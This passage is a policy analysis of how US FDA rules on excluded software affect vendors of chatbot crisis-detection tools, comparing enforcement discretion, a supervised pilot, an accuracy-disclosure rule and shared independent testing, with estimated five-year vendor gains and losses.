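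Evidence is also scarce. The FDA must report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software. According to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), the 2024 report found more benefits than risks but acknowledged that harms may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them. The exclusion therefore makes it hard to collect the evidence the secretary needs. In July 2026 the FDA asked for comments to inform its next report. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the topics included alert fatigue and escalation pathways, both of which matter for a crisis detector.

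An order would not change the wording of any claim about the detector. Wording 1 states no medical purpose, so it does not depend on an exclusion, and wording 4 almost certainly fails the decision support criteria already. An order could apply to the redesigned version that gives a psychologist a weekly list of patients, and to the summary checker if its vendor relies on the decision support exclusion. That possibility gives the checker's vendor a reason to call it administrative support instead, a less informative description of a tool that finds missed drug allergies.

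An order would also treat good and poor vendors alike, because it names a function, not a company. If one poor checker harmed patients, an order could classify all similar checkers as devices, including one whose vendor had published sound test results. The secretary could avoid this with a narrow order, such as one covering only checkers that don't show the source of each statement. A common rule would at least help with a problem Bass, Berry & Sims describes, in which companies with nearly identical products reach different conclusions about device status.

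Akin Gump points to an easier route. Congress also preserved the FDA's authority over any software that meets the criteria for Class III, whichever exclusion applies. The FDA could argue that there isn't enough information to show that the rules for a lower class would make the software safe, though Akin Gump considers this a potentially aggressive reading. It would be especially hard on small vendors, because the less a tool had been tested, the easier it would be to place in the highest class, but it would at least give vendors a reason to test.

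### Protecting vendors that publish their results

The simplest way for the FDA to make honest disclosure safer for vendors is enforcement discretion, which section 520(o)(4) expressly preserves. The agency could announce that it does not intend to require premarket review of software that checks chatbot conversations for signs of crisis if the vendor publishes its test results and reports serious misses. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's device centre plans guidance this fiscal year on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, which would be a natural place for such a policy. But the FDA could withdraw the policy after vendors had published claims that made their tools devices.

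A supervised pilot would give the FDA more control. The TEMPO pilot lets selected companies sell before authorisation, and one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. It is unclear whether a company that sells only a detector could join. Such pilots may also have limits. Medtech Insight's *Software Pre-Certification Program Highlights Needs For Legislative Change, FDA Says* reports that the FDA's findings from an earlier pilot, begun in 2017, included the need for new legislation.

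The third possibility, which seems to have no prominent advocate, is a rule that reporting a tool's accuracy does not by itself make it a device. The FDA would have to look for other evidence of a medical purpose, such as sales to clinics or an alert to a clinician. A vendor could write "flagged 90% of users whom clinicians judged to be at risk" in a table of test results without changing the product's intended use.

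The table shows each vendor's estimated gain or loss over five years from publishing its true figure instead of using wording 1. The estimates again use the earlier example's assumptions and modest demand. In the pilot, the vendors sell from the start and still pay for the study and the review. Under the accuracy rule, they pay for a year-long study but not for the review.

| Rules | Good detector (90%) | Poor detector (60%) |
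|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | −$0.4 million | −$2.5 million |
| Supervised pilot | +$1.2 million | −$2.1 million |
| Accuracy rule | +$1.5 million | −$1.2 million |

Both changes would lead the good vendor to publish its figures and the poor one to publish nothing, so buyers could tell them apart, but only if the published figures are comparable. Otherwise, the poor vendor could test its detector on a few hundred messages it wrote to state suicidal intent outright, and truthfully report 99%. That test would cost little and might bring in as much business as the good vendor's expensive study. In a pilot, the poor vendor could claim 90% on thin evidence and earn about $1.6 million in extra profit before two years of data showed the claim was false, though the study would use up much of that profit.

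Protection should therefore depend on how the vendor tested. A reasonable condition would be that the vendor test on real conversations from users like the buyer's, at the threshold the product ships with, and report the false alarms and the number of people at risk alongside the sensitivity. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a misleading figure, but usually only after buyers had relied on it.

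An American rule would not apply in Europe, where the same sentence on the same website could make the detector a Class IIb device. A vendor selling in both markets would have to keep separate sales material or go on using wording 1 everywhere.

### Independent testing

Buyers would depend less on vendors' claims if someone other than the vendor published test results. The Dresden researchers propose simple, open access tools that anyone could use to check the safety of chatbots on an ongoing basis. The same approach would suit detectors, which can all run on the same set of conversations. The maker of a small wellness app who lacks the staff to test products could look up the results, and so could a school. Published results might have helped the Cincinnati schools that bought a suicide-risk app and could not vouch for it.

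The FDA is considering a more formal version of third-party assessment for generative AI devices. In its paper, the agency asks whether qualified third parties could hold test data that vendors never see, run parts of the assessment or provide expert judges. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also mentions these roles. Secret test data matters because public benchmarks become less useful when test messages end up in training data or when every product scores too well for the test to distinguish them.

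Sharing the test would also make it much cheaper. The worked example's study of 2,800 clinic patients costs $1.4 million. If ten vendors split that cost and ran their detectors on the same recorded conversations, each would pay $140,000. Combined with the accuracy rule, cost sharing would raise the good vendor's gain to about $2.8 million, and the poor vendor would roughly break even by publishing its 60%. Fifty conversations with people at risk would usually be enough to tell these two detectors apart, though telling a 90% detector from an 85% one would take several hundred.

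A clinic study would still provide little evidence about teenagers on a companion chatbot, and patients would have to agree to let strangers' software read some of their most private conversations. Someone would also have to pay for new data as people change how they write to chatbots. Vendors whose tools perform poorly have a reason to refuse to take part, and software licences sometimes forbid customers to publish test results. Large chatbot operators could refuse to buy from vendors that don't take part, and the state laws that require evidence-based methods give them a reason to do so.

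Independent testing would not let the vendor say more under current US law. If a tester bought the detector and published its sensitivity without the vendor's involvement, the result would be weak evidence of the vendor's intent. But if the vendor put the score on its website, or a salesperson sent the link to a telehealth clinic, the FDA could treat that as the vendor's own claim. A vendor with a good detector would have to rely on buyers finding the result themselves, unless the FDA also adopted something like the accuracy rule.
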